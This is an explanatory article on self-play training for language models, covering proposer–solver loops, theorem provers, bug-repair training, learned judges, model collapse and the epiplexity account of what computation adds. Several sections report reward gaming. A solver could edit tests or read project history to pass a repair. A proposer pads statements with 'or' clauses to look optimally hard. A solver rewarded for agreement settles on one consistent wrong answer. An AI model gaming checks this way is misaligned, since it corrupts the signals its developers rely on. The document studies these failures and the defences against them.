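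Voting can improve a model because mistakes often vary more than correct answers do. Suppose the solver gives the right answer 40% of the time and otherwise gives many different wrong ones. The vote will usually pick the right answer, and training will make the solver give it more consistently. But if a single mistake accounts for 50% of the answers, the vote will usually pick it and training will reinforce it. Voting also can't supply an answer that the solver never gives.

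These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Base:

| Stage | Mathematics average | Average including general tests | Voted answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.58 | 27.10 | |
| Solver trained with an untrained proposer | 44.36 | 30.83 | |
| Round 1 | 48.06 | 34.27 | 79% |
| Round 2 | 48.44 | 34.92 | 69% |
| Round 3 | 49.07 | 34.64 | 63% |

Huang and colleagues report gains of 6.49 points in mathematics and 7.54 in general reasoning. The second figure is an average of four scores, one of which is for mathematics. Scores on the three general tests alone rose by an average of 7.9 points, so the benefit extended beyond mathematics.

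Most of the gain came in the first round. The questions then became harder and the vote less reliable, until more than a third of the answers in the solver's training set were wrong. Huang and colleagues measured this on 200 questions per round, treating GPT-4o's answers as correct, so the percentages are approximate. The wider average was falling slightly by the third round. When other researchers later used R-Zero as a baseline, its scores peaked in the second round and then declined, as scores often do in long self-play runs.

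The method also worked less well on models based on Llama. It added 2.7 and 2.1 points in mathematics for two of them, compared with 5.5 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. It did not make human-written problems redundant. A model that went through R-Zero and then trained on a labelled mathematics collection scored 2.35 points higher than one trained on the collection alone.

Researchers have applied the same loop to other kinds of problems. In *MM-Zero* (2026), which trains models to reason about images, a model in a third role writes code that draws a picture for each question. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents that search for information to answer questions.

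### Theorems that a computer can check

Formal mathematics avoids the problem of unreliable votes. In a language such as Lean, a program checks every step of a proof against exact rules. The proposer needs to write only a statement to prove. If the statement is false, the solver won't find a valid proof, and the system can discard the statement.

In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) built a self-play system on this basis to overcome a weakness of the usual method. That method samples many proofs of known statements, keeps the valid ones and trains the model on them. Once the model has proved the easier statements, almost every further attempt fails. At one point in their experiments, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at the unproved statements succeeded.

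They first trained a model on Mathlib, a large library of human-written formal proofs, to both prove statements and propose them. The proposer sees a known theorem, its proof and a lemma (a smaller result) that the proof uses. It then writes a related statement. The solver tries to prove this statement many times, and the proposer later trains on statements that meet these conditions:

- The solver succeeds in some of its attempts, but in no more than a quarter of them.
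- The proof uses the lemma that the proposer received, which keeps the new statement related to the old one.
- The statement passes a filter for elegance.

The solver divides its attempts equally between the generated statements and those in an existing collection, and it trains on the valid proofs of both. It proved at least 47% of the generated statements, so it had far more successes to learn from.

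After generating 3.6 million statements and attempting 241 million proofs, the system had proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, the existing collection. The previous best was about 13%. The solver practised on the LeanWorkbook statements throughout, though without any human proofs, so the 28.5% is not a score on unseen problems. On miniF2F, a separate test, it proved 65.0% of the statements at least once in 3,200 attempts. On a set of 644 university competition problems, it proved only 8.

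The previous best also came from a different system. Dong and Ma made a fairer comparison in another proof language, Isabelle. They took versions of a model from several stages of self-play and continued training each one with either self-play or the usual method. From every starting point, self-play proved more statements for the same number of attempts.

Later gains on stronger models look smaller. *GAR* (Wang et al., 2026) trained problem writing and proving together and improved two newer provers by a relative average of 4.2% on miniF2F. The proposer may also repeat similar material. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) notes that STP's statements tended to concentrate on particular topics, even when the starting theorems were diverse.

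DeepMind's AlphaProof relied much more on human problems. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports that a language model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal ones. Even a bad translation was useful, because it was still a precise statement that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove.

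AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters. It was pretrained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text and then learned from about 300,000 proof steps in Mathlib. During reinforcement learning, it searched for proofs much as AlphaZero searches for moves. It lost one point for each step, which favoured short proofs, and it learned from every proof or disproof that Lean accepted. This phase used as much computing as 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days.

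When AlphaProof couldn't solve a problem, a variant generator wrote simpler, more general or otherwise related versions of it, and AlphaProof trained on these before trying the original again. This training raised the solve rate on two sets of competition problems by 15 percentage points compared with a 12-hour search on one chip.

The variants may not account for the whole 15-point gain, because this training used up to hundreds of chip-days per problem while the search used half a chip-day. Increasing the search from 2 minutes to 12 hours had raised solve rates by just over 10 points. If that trend continued, several hundred times more search would also have raised them substantially.

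At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the competition. Together with a geometry system, it reached a silver medallist's score after several days of computation.

### Creating bugs and repairing them

Software tests can also act as a verifier, and real software is much more varied than short programs. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) had one model damage existing software projects and then repair them.

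As the proposer, the model explores a project and works out how to run its tests. It then creates a bug by removing code or undoing an old improvement from the project's history, and removes or weakens some tests so that they no longer detect the bug. The solver's instructions are these test changes in reverse, which specify what the repaired software must do.

The system checks each bug by running the project. Tests that passed before must fail once the bug is in place, and weakening the tests must hide some of those failures. The system also restores each changed file separately. If restoring a file makes no failing test pass, that file wasn't part of the bug, and the system rejects the proposal.

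A solver could cheat by editing the tests or looking up the original code in the project's history. To prevent this, the system deletes the history before the solver starts and restores the original test files before marking a repair. When a repair fails, the system can use the resulting code as a new problem. These bugs resemble a programmer's mistakes more closely than a missing block of code does.

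A bug that fails the checks earns the proposer −1. A valid bug that the solver always or never fixes earns −0.8, and any other valid bug earns 1 minus 1.8 times the solve rate. The table compares these rewards with those in Absolute Zero and R-Zero, before any other penalties. For R-Zero, the solve rate is the share of answers that match the vote, so it can't be zero.

| Solve rate | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | Bug repair |
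|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | not possible | −0.80 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.26 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.62 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | −0.80 |

Absolute Zero and the bug-repair system reward problems that the solver can barely solve, while R-Zero aims for a 50% success rate, where GRPO's adjustments are largest. Part of the reason may be that the systems' methods of checking answers are not equally reliable on hard problems. The first two run programs, which gives a reliable result even on a very hard task. R-Zero takes a vote among the solver's answers, and when only one or two of ten agree, the vote has probably failed to find the right one.

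Self-play raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, which test whether a model can fix reported problems in real software. Wei and colleagues also trained the same model on the same projects using problem descriptions and tests written or curated by people. The self-play version scored higher throughout training, even though the benchmarks describe problems in ordinary language and the self-play tasks did not.

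The proposer's instructions affected how much the solver learned. When the researchers simply asked for bugs, the proposer ended up making superficial single-line changes, and the solver learned little from them. Continuing to create new bugs also worked better than training only on bugs from earlier rounds, which suggests that the problems need to change as the solver does.

### When nothing can check the answer

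No program can decide whether advice is wise or a story is good. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) nevertheless used self-play to train a model to follow general instructions. They reported that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved without additional data, and did so more effectively than with training methods that used data. In a later version, they added tests of mathematics and coding but dropped the abstract's claim of an advantage over those methods.

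Language Self-Play replaces the verifier with a judge that stays fixed during training. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) argues that a fixed judge limits how far the solver can improve. Once the judge gives all the solver's answers the same score, the scores provide no training signal. *J-Zero* therefore trains the judge as well.

The judge in J-Zero is a reward model that gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. Training rewards the solver for higher scores and the proposer for tasks on which the solver's average score is low. The solver then trains on the tasks where its scores vary most, since these show the clearest difference between its better and worse answers.

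If the judge learned only from its own scores, it could reinforce its own errors. Chu and colleagues instead create pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the models produced it:

- The solver and the proposer both answer the same task. The system treats the solver's answer as better, because only the solver has trained to answer tasks.
- The proposer splits a task into parts, the solver answers each part, and the proposer combines the results. The system treats this combined answer as better than one that the solver wrote in a single step.

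The researchers checked these assumptions by asking Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the answers. It preferred the solver's answer to the proposer's 87.9% of the time at first and about 66% later. It preferred the combined answer only 21.1% of the time in the first round, so most of those labels were probably wrong. From the fourth round on, it preferred the combined answer more than half the time, later reaching 70% to 80%.

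For Qwen3-4B-Base, the average scores were:

| Method | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| R-Zero | 49.64 | 12.66 |
| J-Zero with a fixed judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| J-Zero with a trained judge | 54.38 | 20.81 |

J-Zero kept improving for all ten rounds that the researchers ran, while the version with a fixed judge levelled off after about three. But the fixed judge provided 82% of the total gain on checkable tasks and 60% on open-ended ones. That judge was Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model trained on preferences that people and AI systems had curated together. J-Zero's "zero data" therefore means no new data, and much of its success depends on human judgements collected earlier.

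The experiments also used only pretrained models of up to 8 billion parameters, which had a lot of room to improve. The results don't show whether the method would help a strong reasoning model.

Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Self-Play*, had the narrower goal of solving one hard programming problem without any way to check the solution. As in AlphaProof, the proposer writes easier problems related to the target, and the solver trains on them before attempting the target.

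In one example, the target problem gives a list of numbers and a group size, K. For each number, the solver must find the largest possible common divisor of a group of K numbers that includes it. With the list [4, 6, 12, 9] and K = 2, the answer for 9 is 3, which it shares with 6 or 12. One easier problem from the proposer was to find the largest integer that divides at least K numbers in the list. Another was to count how many numbers each divisor divides. A third was to find the largest divisor of each number that divides at least K numbers in the list, which is the insight needed to solve the target.

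The proposer writes a reference program before it writes the final version of each problem. The system runs this program on test inputs and uses the outputs as the answer key. Writing the problem to match the program makes it less likely that the two will disagree. The proposer's reward is the same as R-Zero's and is highest at a 50% solve rate.

The researchers used Qwen3-8B and problems that it solved at least once in 512 attempts, but in fewer than 70% of them. Without any verifier for the target problem, self-play raised the average share of correct solutions by 35 percentage points. It also beat the other methods with both weak and strong verifiers, and its lead was larger when the verifier was weaker. The gains disappeared on problems that the original model almost never solved.

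So the method still depends on exact checks, but it applies them to the practice problems instead of the target. It works only in subjects where a program can produce the answers to practice problems, which rules out most advice and creative writing.

### What people still supply

All these systems start from a model trained on human text and follow prompts that researchers wrote. Researchers measure their progress on benchmarks built from human-written problems. Most of the systems also use other human material.

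| System | What decides whether an answer is right | Other human material |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Running the program | The Python language, rules for valid tasks and one starting program |
| R-Zero | A vote among the solver's answers | The choice of mathematics as the subject, and rules for filtering questions |
| STP | Lean or Isabelle | Human-written proofs and an existing collection of statements |
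| AlphaProof | Lean | About 1 million problems and 300,000 proof steps |
| Bug repair | Software tests | Real projects with their tests and histories, and the starting model's earlier post-training |
| Language Self-Play | A fixed judge | The starting model's earlier post-training and whatever the judge learned from |
| J-Zero | A judge that trains with the solver | The preferences used to train the original judge |
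| Test-Time Self-Play | The proposer's reference programs | The target problem, the Python language and the starting model's earlier post-training |

Benchmarks can affect the final model. Chu and colleagues stopped each run when its average score on either group of tests began to fall, and kept the version from just before the decline. The human-written tests therefore determined how long the model trained, even though it never trained on them.

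The text used in pretraining also strongly affects how much self-play can add. In Absolute Zero, Qwen's coder model started 3.6 points below the plain model in mathematics but finished 0.7 points above it. The two models are the same size and went through the same self-play loop, so the coder model probably gained more because of what it had already learned about programs. Llama, with slightly more parameters, gained less than half as much overall as either Qwen model.

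Wei and colleagues argue that self-play with almost no outside data can't teach a model anything beyond the rules of its environment and what it already knows. They compare such a model to a person who can learn only by using a Python interpreter. That person could master every detail of the language but would never learn the choices programmers have made in real software, because those choices don't follow from the rules of Python. Their own system therefore starts from real projects.

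## Why self-play stalls

In a closed loop, a model trains on its own attempts at problems it generates itself. Learning from a Python interpreter alone is an extreme case. Since the model receives no outside data, it isn't obvious how it could improve.

These loops usually improve a model for a few rounds and then stall or get worse, as R-Zero did. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern for two mathematics models that trained repeatedly on answers they had labelled themselves. The larger model's average score rose from 45.3 to 50.6 in three rounds, but later rounds added almost nothing or lowered it.

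### Training on unselected text

The objection to self-play is strongest when a model trains on its own text and nothing filters out the bad text. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied chains of models in which each model learns from the previous one's output. Over the generations, the models' output reflects the original text less and less accurately, which they call model collapse.

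Rare material disappears first. If a phrase makes up one in a million of the phrases a model writes, and the next training set contains a million of them, the chance that the phrase never appears is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%. If it doesn't appear, the next model can't learn it from that set, and later models can't recover it. Shumailov and colleagues prove that in a simple version of this process, the output eventually narrows to a single item repeated forever. Real networks add further errors, because they can't represent the text exactly and training doesn't find the best possible fit.

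Researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text, had it write a data set of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Performance on the original text got worse over the generations. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in each generation's training data, performance fell only slightly. They generated the text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, so some of the lost variety may come from that choice.

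Collapse can also be slow. According to *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024), the number of generations a word survives is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, questioned the assumption that each generation's text replaces what came before, since new text on the web accumulates alongside the old. They trained small language models (9 million to 125 million parameters) on a collection of children's stories and then on stories the models wrote. The loss on held-out stories rose with each generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed the same or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones. The larger data set doesn't explain this, because replacing the originals with an equally large set of generated stories still made the models worse,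 though more slowly.

They also proved a version of this result for linear models. Suppose that fitting one batch of generated data adds one unit of error. If each batch replaces the last, the error after n generations is n units. If the batches accumulate, the newest one makes up only 1/i of the data in generation i and adds about 1/i² units, so the total can never exceed

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

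*What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) cites several other studies that found the same benefit from keeping the original data. In the experiment by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so a fixed reference protected the models even though no person had written it. In the team's image experiments, accumulating data only slowed the decline.

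Keeping the original text stops a model from getting much worse, but that doesn't explain how it could get better. Unlike these chains, self-play has a verifier or judge that selects among the model's outputs. Whether selection can add anything new depends on what counts as information.

### What computation can add

The formal version of the objection is the data processing inequality. Let W be some fact about the world, X a body of text that contains evidence about it, and Y anything that a program computes from X without looking at the world again. Then

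I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I(A; B) is the number of bits that A reveals about B. Self-play therefore can't supply a fact that the model's training text doesn't reveal, such as last year's rainfall in Lima.

However, the inequality also seems to rule out learning that self-play is known to produce. The rules of chess and the AlphaZero training program fit in a short file. By the usual measures, the trained network contains hardly any more information than that file, even though it holds megabytes of knowledge about openings, tactics and the value of pieces. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) traces the puzzle to the measures' assumption that the observer has unlimited time to compute. Such an observer could work out all of chess from the rules, so it would learn nothing from AlphaZero's games. A learner with limited time could not work all of this out, so it can still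 learn from the games.

Their alternative measure starts from the shortest way to describe some data X. Among all programs P that run within a time limit T, they choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

|P| is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to record the data once the program has made its predictions. For the best program, the length |P| is the epiplexity of the data, meaning the structure that a learner with this much time can extract. The second term is whatever still looks random to that learner. A long series of coin tosses has almost no epiplexity, because no program can predict it. An endlessly repeated pattern has almost none either, because a very short program predicts it perfectly.

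Finzi and colleagues showed that computation can create epiplexity. They used rows of 64 black or white cells, where a cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. They ran each rule for 48 steps from random starting rows and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. Rule 15 produces a simple repeating pattern, which the models quickly learned in full. Under rule 30, the result looked random and the models made no progress. Under rule 54, the models kept improving slowly, a sign of high epiplexity. All three rules are equally short, so the structure under rule 54 came from running the rule.

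Self-play can use computation in a similar way when a problem is easier to create than to solve. A proposer can multiply the primes 1,009 and 2,003 to get 2,021,027 and ask for the factors. A solver that tries the primes in order has to test 169 of them to find the first factor. With primes hundreds of digits long, multiplication is still quick, but no known method can recover the factors on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

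Mathematicians call a function like this one-way. Take a one-way function that pairs every input X of n bits with exactly one output Y. With unlimited time, either one determines the other completely. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, use a result from Finzi and colleagues to describe what changes when the observer has to finish in a reasonable (polynomial) time:

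H(X given Y) − H(Y given X) ≥ c · log n

H is the number of bits that still look random to that observer, and c is a constant. Working backwards therefore leaves more uncertainty than working forwards, so a solver gains something by learning to do it. The result assumes that one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved, and it guarantees only a small difference in uncertainty.

Difficulty alone isn't enough, though, because a solver that never factors such huge numbers learns nothing from trying. Liu, Qi and colleagues argue that the gap in difficulty between posing a problem and solving it has to suit the solver's current ability and widen as the solver improves. Epiplexity also doesn't measure usefulness. A model could learn a lot about the cellular automaton rule 54 without getting better at anything people want.

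This reply to the objection is convincing for subjects such as mathematics and programming, where the rules are known but not all their consequences have been worked out. It doesn't apply to facts or conventions that a model can't derive from rules.

### Learnable structure during self-play

If self-play works by exposing new structure, the amount of structure in the generated tasks should not fall from round to round. Liu, Qi and colleagues tried to measure this by running Absolute Zero on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for nine rounds and estimating the epiplexity of the tasks in each round.

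The estimate comes from the loss during training. Suppose a model's loss on its first four batches of tasks is 5, 3, 2 and 2 bits, and the fully trained model's loss is 2 bits on each. The differences are 3, 1, 0 and 0, so the model has absorbed about 4 bits of structure. The total is low for random data, because the loss never falls, and for trivial data, because it falls at once.

| Task | Solver's reward, round 1 → 9 | Proposer's reward, round 1 → 9 | Epiplexity over the nine rounds, thousand bits |
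|---|---|---|---|
| Find the program | −0.30 → −0.15 | −0.78 → −0.33 | 76–77 in five rounds, 459–474 in four |
| Find an input | 0.15 → 0.94 | −0.15 → −0.46 | 49–50 in five rounds, 163–183 in four |
| Predict the output | −0.04 → 0.32 | −0.07 → 0.04 | 45 in two rounds, 146–160 in seven |

The solver's reward rose on all three kinds of task, while epiplexity fluctuated with no upward trend. Liu, Qi and colleagues conclude that a rising reward doesn't show that a model still has anything to learn from its own tasks. They also report that the solver's ability declined and the proposer's problems became less varied.

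The measurement may be causing the jumps. The values for each kind of task fall into two narrow bands, which would be odd if the tasks were changing gradually. The method trains for several passes and reports the structure absorbed by whichever pass gives the shortest total description, so a tiny change in the data could move the result from one pass to another. The researchers call the experiments diagnostic and note that few people have validated epiplexity as a measure. The experiment supports the warning about rewards better than it explains why self-play stalls.

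### Self-Guided Self-Play

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* that, in long runs, the proposer learns to earn its reward by generating problems that are artificially hard and don't help the solver. Their remedy, Self-Guided Self-Play, adds a third role, a guide that scores the quality of each generated problem.

They worked with a fixed set of 3,323 mathematics problems in Lean and tried to solve as many as possible. To build the set, they removed problems that earlier provers found easy and those that appeared to be false. All three roles began as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters that had already had a lot of training on Lean proofs. Each round has four steps:

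1. The solver makes eight attempts at every problem in the set.
2. For each problem the solver has never solved, the proposer writes a simpler, related one, and the solver makes eight attempts at that too.
3. The guide scores each new problem.
4. The solver trains on its valid proofs, leaving out problems that it solves more than half the time, and the proposer trains on its rewards.

The proposer's reward is a product:

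reward = difficulty score × guide's score

As in Absolute Zero, the difficulty score is 1 minus the solve rate, or zero if the solver never succeeds. It is also zero if the problem is among the easiest 30% in that round. For the other factor, the guide rates relevance to the unsolved problem from 0 to 5 and complexity from 0 to 4, and marks redundancy as 1 if the problem has assumptions it doesn't need and 0 if it doesn't. Its score is

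relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

but a complexity of 3 or 4 makes the score zero.

Suppose the solver proves a new problem in two of eight attempts, which gives a difficulty score of 0.75. If the guide rates the problem's relevance as 4 and its complexity as 1, and finds nothing redundant, the guide's score is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 and the reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5. A tangled problem with the same solve rate and a complexity of 3 earns nothing. If the researchers had added the two scores instead of multiplying them, the tangled problem would still have earned a reward for its difficulty.

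Without the guide, the share of generated problems whose conclusions were "or" statements rose to over 80%, compared with less than 10% in the original set, and conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. A statement such as "A or B or C" is true if any one of its parts is true, so a proposer can keep adding parts to make a statement confusing while leaving it provable. Lean accepts such a proof, and the solve rate looks ideal. With the guide, both the length and the share of "or" statements stayed close to those of the original problems.

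Without a guide, the solver also had far more solvable problems to train on, yet it solved fewer of the original problems at every stage. The number of solvable problems is therefore a poor measure of how well self-play is working.

To estimate where each method would level off, the researchers fitted a curve to the share of problems solved so far:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the number of responses the models have generated, R₀ is the share of problems solved at the start, and A is the ceiling on that share. C_mid is the number of responses at which the share solved is halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steep the curve is. With invented values of R₀ = 40%, A = 67%, C_mid = 1 million and B = 1, the method would solve 53.5% of the problems after 1 million responses and 64.5% after 10 million.

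The fitted ceiling was 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it, a difference of 1.6 points. When the researchers refitted the curve to random halves of the data, the ceiling varied by about 1.1%, and they advise caution about differences smaller than that. If both ceilings are uncertain by 1.1 points and the errors are independent, the difference between them is uncertain by about 1.6 points, which is as large as the difference itself. Refitting one run also doesn't show how much a second run would differ. The steady lead during training is better evidence that the guide helps than the difference in ceilings is.

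Self-play has a clearer advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning, with a ceiling 7% higher. The reinforcement learning baseline trained the solver in the same way but without generated problems, and in 4 million responses it never solved 1,346 of the 3,323 problems. Self-Guided Self-Play solved almost 10% of these, although it took 8 million responses. A second baseline run would probably have solved a few of them too, since the researchers selected the problems that the first run missed. But the baseline had nearly stopped improving, so more training alone probably wouldn't have closed the gap.

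After 6.3 million responses, the 7-billion-parameter model had also solved more of the problems than DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter version did with four attempts at each. But the smaller model had far more attempts, about 1,900 responses for each problem in the set if those to generated problems are included, and it trained on that set throughout. The result shows that a small model can overtake a much larger one on a fixed set of problems if it trains on them long enough, but not that it is better at mathematics in general.

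In one variant, the researchers stopped showing the proposer the unsolved problems and removed its guide. It wrote plenty of difficult problems, but the solver did no better than with reinforcement learning alone. In another, they didn't train the proposer at all, which is also how AlphaProof's problem generator works. The solver beat the baseline but soon mastered the kinds of problem the proposer wrote. A useful proposer apparently needs both a target and the ability to change through training.

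The guide's instructions also reflect human judgement. During a long trial run, the researchers read the generated problems and rewrote the instructions to penalise the flaws they found. The guide stays fixed after that, so a proposer that trained for much longer might learn to produce flawed problems that the instructions don't cover, as in overoptimization. Bailey and colleagues expect that the hardest problems will require a guide that also learns.

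### When the solver stops varying its answers

A proposer can also fail because of how the solver trains. If reinforcement learning favours successful answers too strongly, the solver eventually gives nearly the same answer every time. This is called entropy collapse, where entropy measures the variety of a model's outputs and is zero when the model always writes the same thing.

Suppose the solver makes eight independent attempts at a problem, each with a 50% chance of success. The chance that all eight succeed or all eight fail is 2 × (1/2)^8, or 0.8%, so the proposer almost always gets some reward for the problem. If the solver instead writes the same proof eight times, the solve rate can only be 0 or 1. The proposer's reward is then zero for every problem, so the proposer can't learn which problems would be useful.

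Bailey and colleagues saw this when they trained the solver with CISPO, an algorithm that, like GRPO, compares each attempt with others at the same problem. The solver's entropy fell quickly, solve rates clustered at 0 and 1, and the proposer stopped learning. Self-play then reached essentially the same ceiling as CISPO alone. Their own training method, which ignores problems the solver already gets right more than half the time, kept entropy stable during self-play. They think the steady supply of new problems helped. CISPO might also work with a bonus for varied answers or a KL penalty, but they didn't test either.

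A fall in variety does more harm in self-play than it would in ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems. In self-play, a second model depends on partial success to generate suitable problems, so a fall in variety also cuts off the supply of those problems.

### Which tasks enter training

The "or" statements were valid problems of little value. Self-play can also fill up with problems with no definite answer. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to prevent this: filtering the tasks before training and tying the rewards to the true answers.

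The experiments used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the task from Absolute Zero in which the solver predicts a program's output. The filter, called a data gate, resembles Absolute Zero's check and admits only programs that work and give the same output twice. The solver's reward depends either on the true output or on agreement, which is the share of its 16 answers that match. The proposer gets a higher reward when the solver fails, which means missing either the true output or the output the proposer claimed.

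Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small artificial language with 15 operations, where every valid program outputs exactly one whole number.

| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Filter | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| True output | True output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
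| Proposer's claim | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Proposer's claim | True output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Proposer's claim | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Every version learned with the filter on, even when neither reward used the true output. Without the filter, every version failed in Python. When the reward depended on agreement, the solver could get the maximum reward by giving the same answer every time, right or wrong, and it learned to do so. Within about 200 steps, its answers agreed almost completely and were almost always wrong.

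The solver rewarded for true outputs failed for a different reason. Without the filter, the proposer wrote programs whose output could change between runs, for example because Python may print the members of a set in a different order. This made the "true" output partly random. In the small language, a program's output can't change between runs, and solvers rewarded for true outputs stayed close to where they started.

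Giving the proposer a true reward didn't stop a solver that trained on agreement from collapsing, and in Python it made the collapse faster. Pu and colleagues suggest that a proposer with access to true outputs writes cleaner problems, which makes it easier for the solver to settle on one answer. The effect may not be general, because in the small language the version with the better-informed proposer ended at 0.38 and the other at 0.18.

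The filter has to be strict. When the researchers let in 5% of the tasks that should have failed, accuracy barely changed, but the gap between the solver's agreement and its true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Test accuracy was still 0.65 when they let in 20%, but only 0.004 at 40%. Even at 40%, an average over several kinds of test was slightly above its starting value, so a developer who watched only the average would have missed the collapse.

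Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering matters more than the design of the reward. That fits these experiments, but their filter relies on a Python interpreter, an outside check that a history essay lacks. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reports a similar pattern, with improvement most reliable when formal verifiers are used and least reliable when models assess themselves. A filter for validity would also have let through the "or" statements that made the Lean proposer useless, since they were valid.

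The filter does not stop self-play from stalling either. In the best Python run, the model improved quickly for about 160 steps while the proposer supplied new tasks, then more slowly as it practised on stored ones, and stopped improving at about step 440. Late in a strictly filtered run, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the pool, mostly because their difficulty no longer suited the solver. Loosening the filter didn't help, and the researchers suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside.

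### Drawing problems from documents

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) brings in outside material throughout training. The proposer reads a passage from one of 20,000 documents and writes a question with an answer taken from it. The solver must answer without seeing the document. Seeing the document gives the proposer an advantage even if it is no cleverer than the solver, and because the answers come from text, the questions can cover subjects where no program can check the answers.

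One passage gives the diameters of the Sun and the Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Early in training, the proposer generated a question asking for the Moon's diameter. Later, it generated one about an alien planet with a moon the size of ours, 374,000 km away, that exactly covers a star the size of the Sun. The question was how far away the star is. Answering it requires recognizing that the ratio of diameter to distance is the same for the moon and the star, which gives about 149.7 million km. The closest answer option is 149.6 million km, the distance given in the passage.

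The proposer's reward depends on the variance of the solver's results, which is p(1 − p) for a solve rate of p:

reward = e^(−(p(1 − p) − 0.25)² / 0.02)

The reward is 1 when the solver succeeds 50% of the time, 0.82 when it succeeds 25% of the time and 0.04 when it always fails. The reward for a badly formed question is −0.1.

The researchers ran the rival methods themselves and averaged the scores over 11 tests of mathematics and general reasoning.

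| Starting model | Before training | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Fixed 32-billion-parameter proposer | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker, 3 billion | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker, 8 billion | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

SPICE did best with all four models, and the documents explain only part of its gain. In a separate comparison on the smaller Qwen model, SPICE scored 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without them. Self-play alone added 4.9 points, and the documents added another 3.2. Keeping the documents but using the reward from Absolute Zero lowered the score from 44.9 to 40.7, so the choice of reward mattered at least as much as the documents.

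The subject of the documents affected what the model learned, and mathematical documents hardly helped with general reasoning. Before training, the smaller Qwen model averaged 40.3 in mathematics and 27.9 in general reasoning. These averages rose to 53.4 and 29.8 with only mathematical documents, and to 44.4 and 37.0 with only general documents.

Outside material can also make the proposer's questions more varied. Yu and colleagues had several models write 1,000 questions each and estimated how many distinct kinds of question each set contained. Without examples, the most varied set, from DeepSeek-V4, had the equivalent of 12 kinds. When the researchers drew examples from all 175 tasks in a human-written collection, the number rose to 29, more than the 20 in the collection itself. They measured only variety and did not test whether a solver would learn more from these questions.

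Basing questions on documents doesn't solve the problem of checking answers. The proposer decides the right answer from its own reading of the passage, so the solver's reward will be wrong if the proposer misreads the passage or asks a question with several good answers. Errors in the documents also pass into training.

SPICE doesn't meet the aim of learning without text, but it needs very little. Its 20,000 passages contain at most about 120 million tokens, less than a millionth of the estimated stock of public text, and the training run used each passage about four times. It's unclear how long such a collection would remain useful. Liu, Qi and colleagues expect self-play on any fixed set of documents to run out of new things to learn, and propose having the model search for new documents based on what the solver gets wrong. They point out that this would require the model to recognise what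 it doesn't know.

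## Self-play in place of pretraining text

Like the other self-play systems for language models, SPICE started from a pretrained model. Replacing pretraining text entirely would mean starting from random parameters, as AlphaZero did, and training only on data generated by computation. Cowsik and colleagues (2026) tried this with very small models in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*.

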